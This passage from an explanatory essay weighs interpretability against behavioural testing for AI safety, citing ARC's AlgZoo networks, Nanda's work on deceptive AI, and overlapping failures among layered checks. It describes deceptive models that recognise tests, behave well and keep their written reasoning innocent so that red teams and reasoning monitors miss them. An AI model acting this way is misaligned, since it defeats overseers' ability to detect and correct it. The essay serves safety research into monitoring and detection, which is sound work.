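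The essay also warns that the finished weights may not be enough to reveal a network's structure. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing except its output for each input. A network's weights might hide its structure just as completely, so the Center wants to record the structure as training creates it. The essay says that researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and calls continued failure on simple cases "a huge red flag".

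### A network with 432 numbers

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center published *AlgZoo*, a set of trained networks small enough to print on a page or two. Each has between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The best-studied ones read a short list of numbers and identify the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of these models, which the Center understands fully, has ten parameters and only has to pick the smaller of two numbers. It multiplies each number by a coefficient and compares the results. For most inputs, the coefficients differ in a way that can't change the answer. For the rest, they match to within about one part in 2,048, so the model can be wrong only when the two numbers are almost equal. From this, the researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands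 of runs to give an equally accurate estimate.

They also more or less understand a model with 32 parameters. They used what they had learned to build one by hand that was 99.99% accurate, compared with 98.5% for the original.

The researchers got stuck on a model with 16 neurons and 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. Some of these track the largest number in the list when one position is left out. In the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 3 or the 7 gives 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 7, the second-largest number. The researchers used this idea to design a model with 22 neurons that is right 99% of the time.

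But most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and small errors in the descriptions matter more as the neurons get more complicated. The researchers couldn't use what they knew to estimate the trained model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, so they have made this a public challenge. A successful method has to match sampling's accuracy with the same amount of computing, on average over many slightly altered copies of the model, so that nobody can win with a lucky guess.

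This is strong evidence that inside knowledge can't yet replace testing. A method that can't account for the ordinary accuracy of 16 neurons is far from being able to rule out a one-in-a-billion failure in a chatbot. The Center's standard is demanding, though, and a partial explanation can still help someone find a fault.

### Several imperfect checks

If neither testing nor inside knowledge is good enough alone, developers can combine them. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doubts that current research will produce a highly reliable way to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, with or without looking inside them. He recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several, but expects even the combination to fall short of high reliability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had become "a big convert to probes" and again recommended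 using several methods.

Suppose a developer has three checks: a team that tries to provoke bad behaviour, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, and a probe for deception. Each misses 10% of deceptive models. If the misses are independent, all three fail together on only one deceptive model in a thousand:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But suppose that the same models account for half of each check's misses because they are good at recognising tests. At least 5% of deceptive models then get past all three checks, 50 times the calculated rate. The hospital's two pumps had the same problem because they shared a power supply.

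The checks' failures probably overlap to some extent. A model that suspects a test can behave well and keep its written reasoning innocent, so both the team and the monitor would miss the problem. The probe might still catch it, since the model would also have to hide something in its internal activity. But if researchers trained the probe on staged examples of deception, it may not recognise real deception, and it would then fail partly for the same reason as the others.

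In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote a program to the same specification. When the researchers ran all the versions on a million inputs, different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because the programmers found the same parts of the problem hard.

The rule of three also applies to measuring the overlap. To show with 95% confidence that the three checks together miss fewer than one deceptive model in 1,000, researchers would have to test the checks on 3,000 deceptive models without missing any. Nobody has that many to test. Researchers can create deceptive models on purpose, but these may be easier to catch than ones that arise by accident.

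Extra checks are still well worth having when their errors overlap. In the example, they reduce the share of deceptive models the developer misses from 10% to about 5%. But they also raise more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 5% of honest models, independently of the others, at least one check will flag about 14% of honest models. A new check helps most if it fails for different reasons from the existing ones, so a probe that works on models that recognise tests would help more than another set of tests.

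### A contest that would settle it

A contest could settle whether inside knowledge supplies what testing misses. One team would train a collection of models, some of which misbehave on rare inputs, and keep the details secret. Two other teams would estimate how often each model misbehaves, using the same amount of computing. One of these two teams could only run the models, while the other could also study their weights and full training records.

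The misbehaviour would have to be too rare for random tests to find and too well hidden for a search to find. Some of it should arise from ordinary training rather than being planted. The organisers could check those cases by brute force on small models, as Wu and Hilton did with 4 billion runs. Some models should have nothing wrong with them, so that a team couldn't win by reporting misbehaviour every time.

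If the team with inside access gave estimates within a factor of ten of the truth where the testers could only report that they had found no failures, and kept doing so as the models grew, it would be hard to argue that a record of behaviour is enough. If the testers did just as well, developers would have little reason to pay for explanations as evidence of safety. The same contest could measure how often both teams missed the same model, which anyone who wants to layer their methods needs to know. The Center's challenge with 432 parameters is a much easier version, because that model gets about one answer in 20 wrong, often enough to measure by counting errors.
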